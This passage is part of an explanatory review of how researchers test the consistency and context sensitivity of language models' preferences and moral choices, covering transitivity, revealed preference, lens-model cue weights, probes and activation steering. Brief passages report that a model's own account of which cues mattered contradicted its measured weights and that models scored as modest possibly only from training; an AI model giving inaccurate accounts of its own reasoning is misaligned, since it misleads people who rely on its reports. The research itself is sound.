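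Averaging several rounds of each person's ratings helps more. The average of four rounds has a reliability of about 0.90, which raises the limit to about 0.93. Lowering the model's temperature also raises its reliability, but perhaps only by making it consistently give one of two answers it used to alternate between, which could raise or lower its agreement with people.

### Counting circular triads

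Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has made a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the standard method of counting these triads to Kendall and Smith, who used it to test whether judges in paired-comparison experiments were reliable. For example, if someone compares five paintings in all ten possible pairs, and the paintings win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, then three of the ten possible triads are circular.

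1. Five paintings form ten different triads.
2. In a triad that is not circular, one painting beats both of the others. A painting with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so the five paintings do it in 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7.
3. The other three triads are circular.
4. For an odd number n of options, the largest possible number of circular triads is (n³ − n)/24, which here is 5. For an even number it is (n³ − 4n)/24.
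5. Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A coefficient of 1 means that there are no circular triads, so the paintings would have won 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. Tossing a coin for every pair would make a quarter of the triads circular on average, or 2.5 out of ten, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5. The visitor's 0.4 is slightly worse than that average, though five paintings are too few to show that the choices were random.

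Some groups of three choices cannot reveal an inconsistency. If the visitor picks the abstract over the landscape and the portrait over the landscape, either choice between the abstract and the portrait is consistent with the first two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore scores a group only when the first two choices form a chain, such as the abstract over the landscape and the landscape over the portrait.

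Noise can also produce circles. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, visitors chose the abstract over the landscape 75 per cent of the time, the landscape over the portrait 60 per cent and the abstract over the portrait 82 per cent. These figures all fit one ranking, but a single round of the three choices would still form a circle about 16 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to repeat each choice and test the choice probabilities.

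### Are models' choices transitive?

Transitivity can be applied to probabilities more or less strictly. Under weak stochastic transitivity, a decider that usually picks the abstract over the landscape and the landscape over the portrait must also usually pick the abstract over the portrait. Under strong stochastic transitivity, it must pick the abstract over the portrait at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. If the higher of those two rates is 75 per cent, a model that picks the abstract over the portrait only 65 per cent of the time violates the strong condition without choosing in a circle.

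This may explain why researchers disagree about how transitive models are. Mazeika and colleagues found almost no circular preferences in the largest models they tested. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the strong condition and finds significant violations in every model and dataset, including Moral Machine dilemmas. The models had more violations than the paper estimates would arise if each model had one ranking and added independent noise to each comparison.

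The excess could come from mixing several rankings. Suppose one visitor ranks the paintings, from best to worst, as abstract, landscape, portrait. A second ranks them landscape, portrait, abstract, and a third ranks them portrait, abstract, landscape. Two of the three prefer the abstract to the landscape, two prefer the landscape to the portrait, and two prefer the portrait to the abstract. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each visitor's ranking is consistent. A model that ranked the paintings differently from one call to the next could produce the same pattern.

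Language models may also lack a clear ranking of moral values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models to choose between violations of different values and reads the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. Most sets of choices produced weak or unstable orderings under three versions of probabilistic transitivity. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compares choices between two moral concerns with choices among three. GPT-4o favoured sanctity over authority in one set of three concerns and the reverse in another. Claude 3 showed the same kind of reversal between care and fairness. These reversals could be reasonable if the scenarios differed in how serious each violation was.

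### Two routes to the same value

Numerical answers allow stricter tests, because they should match in size as well as direction. Suppose a model estimates that Anna would pay at most $300 for a print of the abstract and $240 for one of the landscape. If both prints cost $200, she should become indifferent between them when the abstract's price rises by $60, and the model should give that figure when asked directly. Its estimate of how much more she would pay for the abstract than for the portrait, added to its estimate of how much more she would pay for the portrait than for the landscape, should also equal $60.

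In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues ran both tests on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They described a person's preferences and asked each model to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that person, with 15 calls per question.

Depending on the model, the direct comparison differed from the two separate valuations by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons. Adding up smaller steps produced a significant mismatch in 6 to 69 per cent of 96 comparisons. Most mismatches did not change which option was preferred. The direct comparison and the separate valuations clearly favoured opposite options in one to six of the 48 cases, and adding up smaller steps reversed the preference in at most four of the 96.

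The number of significant mismatches also depends on how noisy a model's answers are. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest, but even the best-fitting single set of values differed from its answers about hotels by 45 per cent of the price, the largest error of any model. Its answers probably varied so much between calls that real mismatches were hard to detect. The other five models had errors of 19 to 36 per cent on hotels, and no model's error exceeded about 6 per cent on flights or apartments. Ford and colleagues warn that these domains are not directly comparable, because they asked different combinations of questions about each.

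Ford and colleagues' tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Someone with a tight budget might break this assumption without being confused. The models were also estimating another person's values, and perfectly consistent estimates could still be wrong. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the results do not show that models are less consistent than people. They suggest asking people as a next step.

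### The revealed-preference test

Economists can also test whether choices from many different sets of options fit one ranking. Suppose Anna spends £12 on postcards. When abstracts cost £1 and landscapes £2, she buys two abstracts and five landscapes. When the prices are swapped, she buys five abstracts and two landscapes. Each time, she could have bought the other selection for £9 and kept £3. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the first selection, and her second implies the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of choices. If someone's choices satisfy the axiom, some utility function can explain them all.

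The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can shrink without leaving a contradiction. Anna's contradiction disappears when both budgets shrink to £9, because the other selection would then have used up her whole budget each time. Her index is 9/12, or 0.75. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted this test to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each answer was a whole number from 0 to 5. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of five answers, all of which satisfied that round's equation. For example, the answers might have to add up to 12, with the answer about truth counted twice. Agreeing one point more about truth would then mean agreeing two points less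 across the other questions. Between rounds, Seror varied which question counted double and which answers had to rise or fall together, much as a shop might change its prices.

Even a coherent model's preferred set might not be among the 100, so Seror did not require perfect consistency. For each model, Seror generated 1,000 series of random choices from the same lists and checked how many had an index at least as high as the model's. None of the 39 models, mostly from 2024, satisfied the axiom fully, but two did better than 99 per cent of their random series, and another five did better than 95 per cent. These seven included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

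Seven of the 39 models passed the usual 95 per cent threshold. About two would pass if all 39 chose at random, so the seven passes probably reflect some real structure. Seror concludes that these seven behaved as if they had approximately stable moral preferences. That seems generous, because the lowest index among them was 0.333, meaning the budgets had to shrink to a third before the contradictions vanished. Several models in the study chose "Option 1" throughout.

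Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers, and most were close to the middle of the scale. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the seven, answered 0 to all five questions when it could answer freely, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror takes gaps like this as a sign that models under-report some of their moral views. But random choices from these lists would also average near the middle, so the estimates may partly reflect noise.

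### Stated principles and choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare what models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave the models forced choices in specific situations. Their main measure is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its choices follow it. For example, a model that endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50% of the time scores 0.4.

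The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1, the largest possible. Gu and colleagues conclude that small changes in context often switch the principle a model applies.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. One general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of its specific cases asks whether a car should hit two people to save five. Someone can accept the first and refuse the second. Another general question asks the model to predict whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the specific case asks it to play Peter and say which of two women he likes. A third asks whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, and a specific case makes the model choose "she" or "he" for an engineer. Choosing either pronoun once doesn't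 break the principle, but always choosing "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses would.

A fair test of consistency needs a principle that rules out at least one of the choices. If Ben believes that a patient's health comes before any rule, he has to release the drug to be consistent, even if a rule forbids it. If he believes only that a patient's health matters a great deal, he can consistently make either choice, because he may think the rule matters more.

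*Right vs. Right* (2024) examines whether models favour the same value in different situations. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time and long-term over short-term benefits 84 per cent of the time. These figures exclude scenarios where a model's answer changed across the four versions of the prompt. A higher figure does not always indicate greater coherence, because someone who weighs how much truth and how much loyalty are at stake should sometimes choose loyalty. A model that chose truth every time might be following a rigid rule.

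### Ratings and decisions about disability

In Poland, disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because of a very limited ability to live independently. For *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 doctors, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model three times at the default temperature. The doctors, psychologists and models rated each person's level of functioning from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no to whether the person needed such care.

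Wodziński and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the ratings and the decisions to grant care, for either the experts or the models, although one would expect more decisions to grant care where the ratings were lower. They describe both groups as inconsistent.

The evidence for this is weak. The samples were small, so the researchers could have missed a real relationship. They also appear to have compared assessors' ratings with how often each assessor granted care, which does not show who received it. Suppose Anna rates four people 1, 2, 3 and 4 and grants care to the two she rated lowest. Ben rates each person one point higher and grants care to the same two. Both decide coherently, but their average ratings differ even though they grant care equally often. A better test would check whether each assessor granted care to the people they rated lowest.

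A low rating of functioning also does not necessarily mean that a person needs constant care. Doctors and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but doctors granted care in an average of 3.7 of ten cases and psychologists in 5.4. The models averaged 3.6. In interviews, most psychologists counted communication and emotional and social needs among a person's "basic life needs". Most doctors and models concentrated on physical needs such as eating, washing and dressing. The two professions may therefore have applied different standards to the same facts, and such a disagreement does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

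Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more plausible example of inconsistency. It included communication in its definition of basic needs, but how often it granted care did not reflect this. On a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, the models averaged 41 points out of 45 and the experts averaged 29. Higher scores did not go with a closer match between ratings and decisions in either group. The models' high scores may only reflect training to sound modest.

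### The money pump

The money-pump argument tries to show that a decider should be consistent even when no option is correct. Suppose Anna prefers an abstract painting to a landscape, the landscape to a portrait, and the portrait to the abstract, and would pay £1 to exchange any painting for one she prefers. She owns the portrait. A dealer takes £1 to exchange it for the landscape, another £1 to exchange that for the abstract, and another £1 to give her the portrait back. She now owns the same painting as before and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can start again.

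Anna is worse off by her own standards, so the argument does not depend on which painting is best. It also applies to moral choices. A hospital manager with circular preferences among three rules for releasing drugs at night could keep changing the rule, paying to retrain the staff each time, and end up back at the rule she started with.

Anna could escape by foreseeing the exchanges and refusing the first, and most people never meet such a dealer. But circular preferences cause trouble even without a dealer. If Anna can choose any of the three paintings, she will prefer another to whichever she picks, so she cannot use her preferences to decide which to take.

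The money pump is an argument against circular preferences, and it gives Ben no direct reason to decide the same way every night. Fairness may give him one, because if two patients with the same condition arrive on different nights and only one gets the drug, the other can reasonably ask why.

### Learning, incomparable options and indifference

A change of answer may reflect learning. If Anna withholds the drug in four sessions, thinks about it and releases it in the next four, her stability is only 50 per cent, but she may have good reasons for her new view. Someone who alternates between the answers also has a stability of 50 per cent, so researchers should look at the order of the answers as well as their shares. A dealer could not repeatedly exploit a single change of mind. Learning cannot explain changes between separate calls to a fixed model version that carries nothing over between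 them. It could explain a change in a new version, if further training gave the model better reasons for its answer.

Another reply is that some options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a pharmacist is torn between releasing the drug and keeping the rule, and then learns that the drug works slightly faster than expected. If the options had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make releasing the drug the better choice. If the pharmacist is still torn, the options were probably not equal. A choice between incomparable options need not express a preference, so a circle of such choices need not reveal circular preferences. But the pharmacist could still give up the faster drug to keep the rule, then give up the rule for a slower drug, and end up plainly worse off. Avoiding this requires remembering what one has already given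 up.

The best-supported reply is that rough indifference looks like inconsistency. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's intransitive choices cluster among options of nearly equal value, and that serious violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. The close calls in the kidney studies fit this pattern. Near-indifference also limits how much money a dealer can take from Anna, since she would not pay £1 to exchange paintings she likes almost equally. This explanation is less complete for models, because *Multiple latent orderings* found more violations than a single ranking with independent noise could produce.

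Researchers could test these explanations by slightly improving one option and repeating the choices. A person or model that was nearly indifferent should now favour the improved option, whereas one facing incomparable options may still favour neither. If the preferences are firm and really circular, they should stay circular after a small improvement.

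## Sensitivity to cues and the moral context of a case

A decider can also give a different answer because the case has changed, which is not inconsistency. Anna does this when she learns that the nerve damage would heal. If pharmacists release the drug 80 per cent of the time when the damage is permanent and 20 per cent of the time when it would heal, their sensitivity to this cue is the difference between the two rates, a fall of 60 percentage points.

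If a researcher pooled the two versions, this response would look like inconsistency. Suppose one model releases the drug with a probability of 0.8 when the damage is permanent and 0.2 when it would heal, while another does so with a probability of 0.5 in both versions. If the versions are used equally often, both models release the drug half the time. The variance of a yes-or-no choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for both. For the first model, the variance within each version is only 0.16, and the other 0.09 comes from the difference between the versions. So 36 per cent of its variation is a response to the cue and the rest is inconsistency, whereas all of the second model's variation is inconsistency. Separating the two requires repeated answers to each version, and it does not show whether the choice should depend on the cue.

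### Who decides which cues are relevant?

Personal relationships are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than healing or the order of the answers. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might for their own child. The law and the illness are the same in both cases. On a strictly impartial view, the stranger's suffering matters just as much, so the relationship is no reason to break the law. On another view, parents owe their children more than they owe strangers, and a parent who felt no difference would be failing their child.

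The answer may also depend on the role of the person deciding. If Ben released drugs without a signature for his daughter but for no one else, he would be abusing his position as a pharmacist. But as her father, he may have good reason to spend the night calling every doctor he knows.

The relationship still qualifies as a relevant cue, because it counts as a reason in a serious moral view. This permissive standard does not settle whether the cue should change the decision, or by how much, so researchers can report sensitivity to relationships without calling it a strength or a fault. They could also tell people that a cue influenced them and ask whether they stand by its influence. Anna might defend having favoured her daughter, but she would probably be embarrassed to have favoured the answer at the top of the page. This test is imperfect, since people sometimes defend their prejudices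 too.

A language model has no family, so given a prompt in which its own family is in danger, it can only answer as some imagined person would. But when a user asks about "my daughter", even an impartial adviser can take the user's duties to her into account.

### Cue weights and the lens model

Real cases contain many cues, and researchers often have only a record of past decisions. The lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik was designed for judgements of this kind. A doctor cannot see a disease directly and has to infer it from cues such as fever and a rash. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it indicates the disease, and a weight, which is how much it influences the doctor. Researchers estimate the weights by regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts the judgements from the cues:

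J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + …

J is the judgement, each C is the value of a cue, each b is that cue's weight and b₀ is a constant. The weights together are the judge's cue policy. Suppose Anna and a colleague, Clara, each rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour releasing the drug in four cases.

| Case | Anna | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, damage would heal | 15 | 25 |
| Adult, permanent damage | 65 | 25 |
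| Child, damage would heal | 35 | 55 |
| Child, permanent damage | 65 | 75 |

Permanent damage raises Anna's rating by 50 points for the adult and 30 for the child, so its weight is the average, 40. By the same method, her weight for the patient being a child is 10. Clara's weights are 10 for permanent damage and 40 for a child. Anna's policy predicts ratings of 20, 60, 30 and 70, which are close to her real ones.

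Researchers usually model yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, in which each weight is how much the log-odds of "yes" change with a cue. Researchers who study past decisions did not assign the cues at random, so a weight may partly reflect something missing from the data. For example, if children's charts tend to include a note from a worried parent, the weight for children may include the effect of the note.

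### Putting a second judge in place of the truth

The original lens model compares a judge with the truth, such as whether the patient really had the disease. The pharmacist's case has no agreed truth, but a second judge can take its place. The agreement between two judges, measured as the correlation between their judgements, is then approximately:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

G is the correlation between the judgements that the two cue policies predict, so it measures how well the policies match. R₁ is the correlation between the first judge's actual judgements and those that judge's policy predicts, and R₂ is the same for the second judge. This simpler form omits the full equation's term for any agreement between the parts of the judgements that the policies do not explain.

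For Anna and Clara, G is 0.47 and each R is 0.97, so the formula gives an agreement of 0.44, but the actual correlation between their ratings is 0.39. The omitted term accounts for the difference, because when the patient is a child, permanent damage matters less to Anna and more to Clara. A formula that only adds up the cues cannot represent this.

The same level of agreement can have different causes. Suppose a model follows its own policy closely (R = 0.95). If that policy nearly matches a person's (G = 0.9) but the person follows theirs only loosely (R = 0.6), the agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.51. The agreement is also 0.51 if the policies match less well (G = 0.6) but the person follows theirs closely (R = 0.9). Retraining the model would achieve little in the first case, because it already weighs the cues much as the person does, whereas in the second it weighs them differently.

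A judge can be consistent and still have a low R. Someone who releases the drug only when the patient is a child and the damage is permanent follows a strict rule, but adding up the separate effects of the cues captures that rule poorly. Repeating the cases would distinguish this person from an erratic judge, because this person would give the same answers again.

### A court, a bank and their cue policies

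*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compares the cue policies of language models with those of two organisations. The first is the European Court of Human Rights. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation, and used GPT-5.4-mini to code each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there had been a long delay. Ten models decided the same cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett used logistic regression to estimate the weight that the court and each model gave each cue, and cosine similarity to compare each model's weights with the court's. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

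The similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models with more similar weights also matched more of the court's verdicts. When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, the similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that matches the court poorly at first can therefore still apply the court's policy when the prompt describes it.

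Cosine similarity compares two judges' weights, while G compares the judgements those weights predict. Suppose one bank officer looks only at the length of a loan and another only at its size, and the two cues correlate at 0.8. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but G is 0.8 because long loans are usually large. A low cosine similarity can therefore exaggerate how differently two judges would decide.

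The second organisation is a German bank, represented by an older set of 1,000 credit decisions. The five models' similarity to the bank ranged only from −0.25 to 0.06. In a balanced sample, the models matched between 44 and 54 per cent of the bank's decisions, while a regression on the cues matched 71.5 per cent. The models' decisions were easier to predict from the cues than the bank's were. Given one approved and one rejected applicant, a regression would rank them correctly 78 per cent of the time for the bank and at least 91 per cent for every model. In lens-model terms, the models appear to have followed their own policies closely, but those policies were unlike the bank's.

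The bank had also given weight to applicants' sex and marital status, and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's policy to the models, the average share of weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share on sex and marital status hardly changed, and the share on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models. Some of this fall may be arithmetic, because a rise in one cue's share must reduce others. But Claude Haiku 4.5's share on foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03, which suggests the model was not simply copying the bank.

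Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with such small weights. A model's own account of which cues matter is therefore a poor substitute for estimating their weights from its decisions.

### Representing a cue and using it

If a cue does not affect a language model's answer, the model may have failed to represent it, or may have represented it but given it no weight. Researchers must usually infer which of these happened in people, but they can examine the numbers inside a language model's network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) does this by dividing the judge's side of the lens model into two stages. The language model first turns the cues in a text into an internal representation, then reads an answer out of that representation.

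The tasks in this research have correct answers, which makes the two stages easier to measure. One task is to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers, and compared them with the model's own answers. Both are scored by d′, which is 0 at chance, higher when they separate true and false statements more clearly, and negative when they tend to rank false statements as more likely to be true.

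In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After developers trained the models on example conversations, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest possible score, for Apertus. The information was already in the models before this training, but OLMo 2 made little use of it in its answers and Apertus used it wrongly.

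Six families of models became less accurate on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text after further training, although probes could still tell the texts apart. For short chat messages, Laubrock also calculated G between the models' cue policies and the cues' actual validity, which was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B and −0.61 for Qwen3 8B. These models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, but in these messages these features were more typical of people.

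A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A classifier that only counted words separated the chat messages at least as well as the probes did, so the probes may have found patterns that the model carried but did not use. The evidence of use is stronger for the negated statements. Laubrock copied the trained models' internal numbers for the few words after each statement into the base models, halfway through the network. The base models then answered as well as the trained ones, so these numbers affected the answers.

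In moral decisions, too, a model might represent a cue without using it. For example, it might represent that the patient is a child and still decide as it would for an adult. This may not be a failure, but if it is, the failure is in using the cue, and explaining the case more clearly might not change the answer.

### Noticing a cue that nobody points out

Ready-made dilemmas leave almost nothing to notice, because their writers have already selected the facts that matter and removed the rest. A pharmacist at work may have to infer that a patient is a child from a body weight on the fourth page of a chart, or realise that nobody has asked about allergies. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge this limit of their dilemmas, whose base versions average only 36 words. Someone who weighs every cue in such a text sensibly could still miss most of the cues in a hospital.

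Researchers could measure how often a model notices a cue by presenting the cue both plainly and among other details. Suppose a model becomes 30 percentage points more likely to release the drug when the prompt states that the patient is a child, but only 6 points more likely when the child's age appears among 40 lines of records. If the cue has its full effect whenever the model notices it and none otherwise, the model notices the age in the records about a fifth of the time. The same test would work with people, who might do no better than the model when tired at the end of a night shift.

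Short dilemmas can also exaggerate sensitivity. In a text of 36 words, an extra clause about a victim's screams is conspicuous, and a model may treat it as a hint about the expected answer. A researcher could check for this by adding an equally long clause about something irrelevant, such as the weather. Sauter and Schirmer did not include such a control, so their results are best read as evidence of sensitivity to conspicuous cues.

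### Contextual MoralChoice

Sauter and Schirmer built their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, from 680 deliberately difficult dilemmas by Scherrer and colleagues, each based on a moral rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". They kept the dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three new versions of each, adding a different kind of context in each version, and the researchers removed versions that were unnatural or unworkable. This left 302 base scenarios, 108 of which had all three kinds of added context.

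In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The added contexts are:

- **Consequences:** killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotion:** a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are "your family".

There were 269 versions with consequences, 138 with emotion and 178 with a relationship. The added context always favours breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer intended it to change the emphasis, not the outcomes, but the gang's further crimes are new information that gives another reason to kill the leader. The screams mostly convey suffering that a reader could already have assumed. A larger response to consequences in a case like this may partly reflect a stronger reason to break the rule.

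The researchers tested the 22 models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in November 2025 with reasoning turned off. They measured each shift as the change in a model's likelihood of breaking the rule, averaged over several question forms (the marginal action likelihood). In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. With added context, nearly all became more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotion and then relationship, though some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not follow this order. Turning reasoning on made little difference to GPT-5.1, but it reduced Qwen3-8B's response to consequences from 0.175 to 0.116.

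Models that followed the rules most firmly in the base scenarios shifted about as much as the others. When Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average with added context against its base average, the slope was 1.07 for consequences, 0.87 for emotion and 0.89 for relationship. A slope of 1 would mean that the shift did not depend on the base average. With only 22 models the slopes are uncertain, and the one for consequences could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.86 to 1.28, but following the rules firmly in the base scenarios clearly does not guarantee that a model will ignore added context. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models generally shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

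### What moved people

The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people. Each person saw only one version of any scenario and chose between the two actions. The human choice probability is the share of people who chose to break the rule. These scenarios involved four rules, about killing, taking away freedom, breaking the law and doing one's duty. The table compares the human shifts with the models' average shifts for all scenarios under the same four rules, with each rule weighted equally.

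| Added context | People (95% interval) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.095 |
| Emotion | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.074 |
| Relationship | 0.122 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.058 |

The order for people is the reverse of the order for models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that emotion and relationships affect quick intuitions, while weighing consequences takes deliberation. This fits the survey, which told people to follow their gut feeling. If so, people who had time to think might respond more like the models, but the survey did not test this. The extra information in the consequence versions cannot explain the reversal on its own, since people and models read the same kinds of text.

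The reversal is uncertain because the three human intervals overlap widely and the researchers did not test the shifts against each other. Even the models' 0.058 for relationship lies within the human interval. The survey provides good evidence that all three kinds of context move people towards breaking the rule, but only weak evidence about which moves them most. Most participants were under 35 and from European cultural backgrounds, and people elsewhere may weigh family ties differently.

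### Small shifts and complete reversals

People and the newer models differed more clearly in decisiveness. In 12 of the 20 base scenarios, between 30 and 70 per cent of people chose to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models had choice probabilities in that range for at most four scenarios. As with the driving dilemmas, the human figures may reflect disagreement between people rather than individual doubt.

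Because of this difference, people and models can have the same average shift but behave differently. If the share of people breaking the rule rises by 10 percentage points in each of ten scenarios, the average shift is 0.10. A model that goes from never to always breaking the rule in one scenario and doesn't change in the other nine has the same average. Some models did reverse completely in a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, going from never choosing the ban to always choosing it when a clause about consequences was added. People shifted moderately.

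In other scenarios, context affected people's answers much more than the models'. When soldiers had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three kinds of context had a large effect on people but barely any on the models. Sauter and Schirmer think training models to follow instructions may explain this. In cases of assisted death, a vivid description of agony also had no effect on most models, perhaps because of safety training.

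The choice of scale also affects how sensitive models look compared with people. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 are both 10 percentage points, but in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression measures cue weights, the first is about 1.21 and the second about 0.41. Since models tend to start closer to 0 than people do, they can look about as sensitive as people in percentage points and much more sensitive in log-odds.

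### Agreement on cases and agreement on shifts

A model can agree with people about the base cases and still respond differently to context. Suppose 60 per cent of people would break a rule for a stranger and 72 per cent would for a relative. A model that breaks the rule with probability 0.60 in both cases matches people on the stranger but does not respond to the relationship. Another model's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.32. It favours keeping the rule in both cases, unlike most people, but it shifts by the same 12 percentage points as they do. The shift is the difference between the two probabilities, so it does not depend on the starting point.

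Sauter and Schirmer checked whether models and people made the same choice in each base scenario: favouring the rule, favouring breaking it or being close to evenly divided. For each kind of context, they also correlated the shifts it caused in a model's decisions with the shifts in people's across the 20 scenarios. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the base scenarios, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 50 per cent, but its correlations were −0.12 and 0.15.

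Despite these examples, models with higher base agreement tended to have shifts closer to people's. Across all 22 models, base agreement correlated at about 0.61 with the average of the three shift correlations. GPT-4o mini, which had the highest base agreement at 65 per cent, also had shifts that tracked people's fairly well. Sauter and Schirmer describe the two kinds of agreement as only partly separate. The last stage of training is probably one reason a model can match people on one and not the other. OpenHermes and Mistral-7B-Instruct started from the same base model and had equal base agreement, but Mistral's shifts hardly matched people's.

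The small survey also limits how high these correlations could be. If about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, the measured shift for a single scenario would have a standard error of roughly 0.11. For consequences, the human shifts varied between scenarios by about that much, so all of that variation could be noise. For emotion and relationship, noise would account for about half the variance, so even a model that matched people's true shifts perfectly would correlate with the measured shifts at only about 0.7. The models' correlations averaged 0.17, which may understate how closely they follow people. A survey with several hundred people per version would give a much better estimate.

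### Steering a model's response to context

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control how strongly a model responds to context. They used activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. The method, which they tested only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, works as follows:

1. Give the model a base scenario and the same scenario with added context, and record its internal numbers at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer.
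2. Subtract the first set of numbers from the second. What the scenarios share largely cancels out, leaving a direction associated with the context.
3. Average these directions over 106 pairs of scenarios, giving more weight to pairs in which the context made the model more likely to break the rule. Leave out pairs in which it did not.
4. When the model processes a new scenario, add a multiple α of the average direction to its internal numbers, then rescale them to their original overall size.

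A positive α should strengthen the response to context, and a negative one should weaken it. On 32 held-out scenarios, each unit of α changed the measured shift by 0.022 for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationship. At α = −5, the shifts fell to zero or below. Steering usually had a stronger effect than a written instruction to emphasise or ignore the context, and it lowered scores on general tests by only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

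It is less clear that the method controls sensitivity. The researchers steered the version with added context and compared it with an unsteered base scenario. A direction that only made the model more willing to break rules would produce the same result. When they steered the base scenarios, each step of α raised the probability of breaking the rule by 0.025, 0.028 and 0.020, about as much as in the versions with context. Steering both versions by the same amount would therefore move both probabilities together and hardly change the gap between them.

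That matters because a developer would normally steer every prompt, whether or not it contained the cue. A model assisting a pharmacist, if steered to ignore family ties, might just become stricter with everyone. To show that steering controls sensitivity to the cue, researchers would need to steer the stranger's case and the child's case equally and find that the difference between the model's responses had changed.

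## Question wording, answer order and labels

The form of a question includes its wording, the order and labels of its answers, and the scale for the reply. These are all irrelevant cues as long as the case stays the same. If a model answers "no" when asked whether the pharmacist should release the drug, and also "no" when asked whether the pharmacist should withhold it, it has given opposite advice about the same patient.

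### Inaction, altruism and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies in which models either advised a person or answered as a person would. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were given the same 22 dilemmas as a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the other 13, the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, in cases such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

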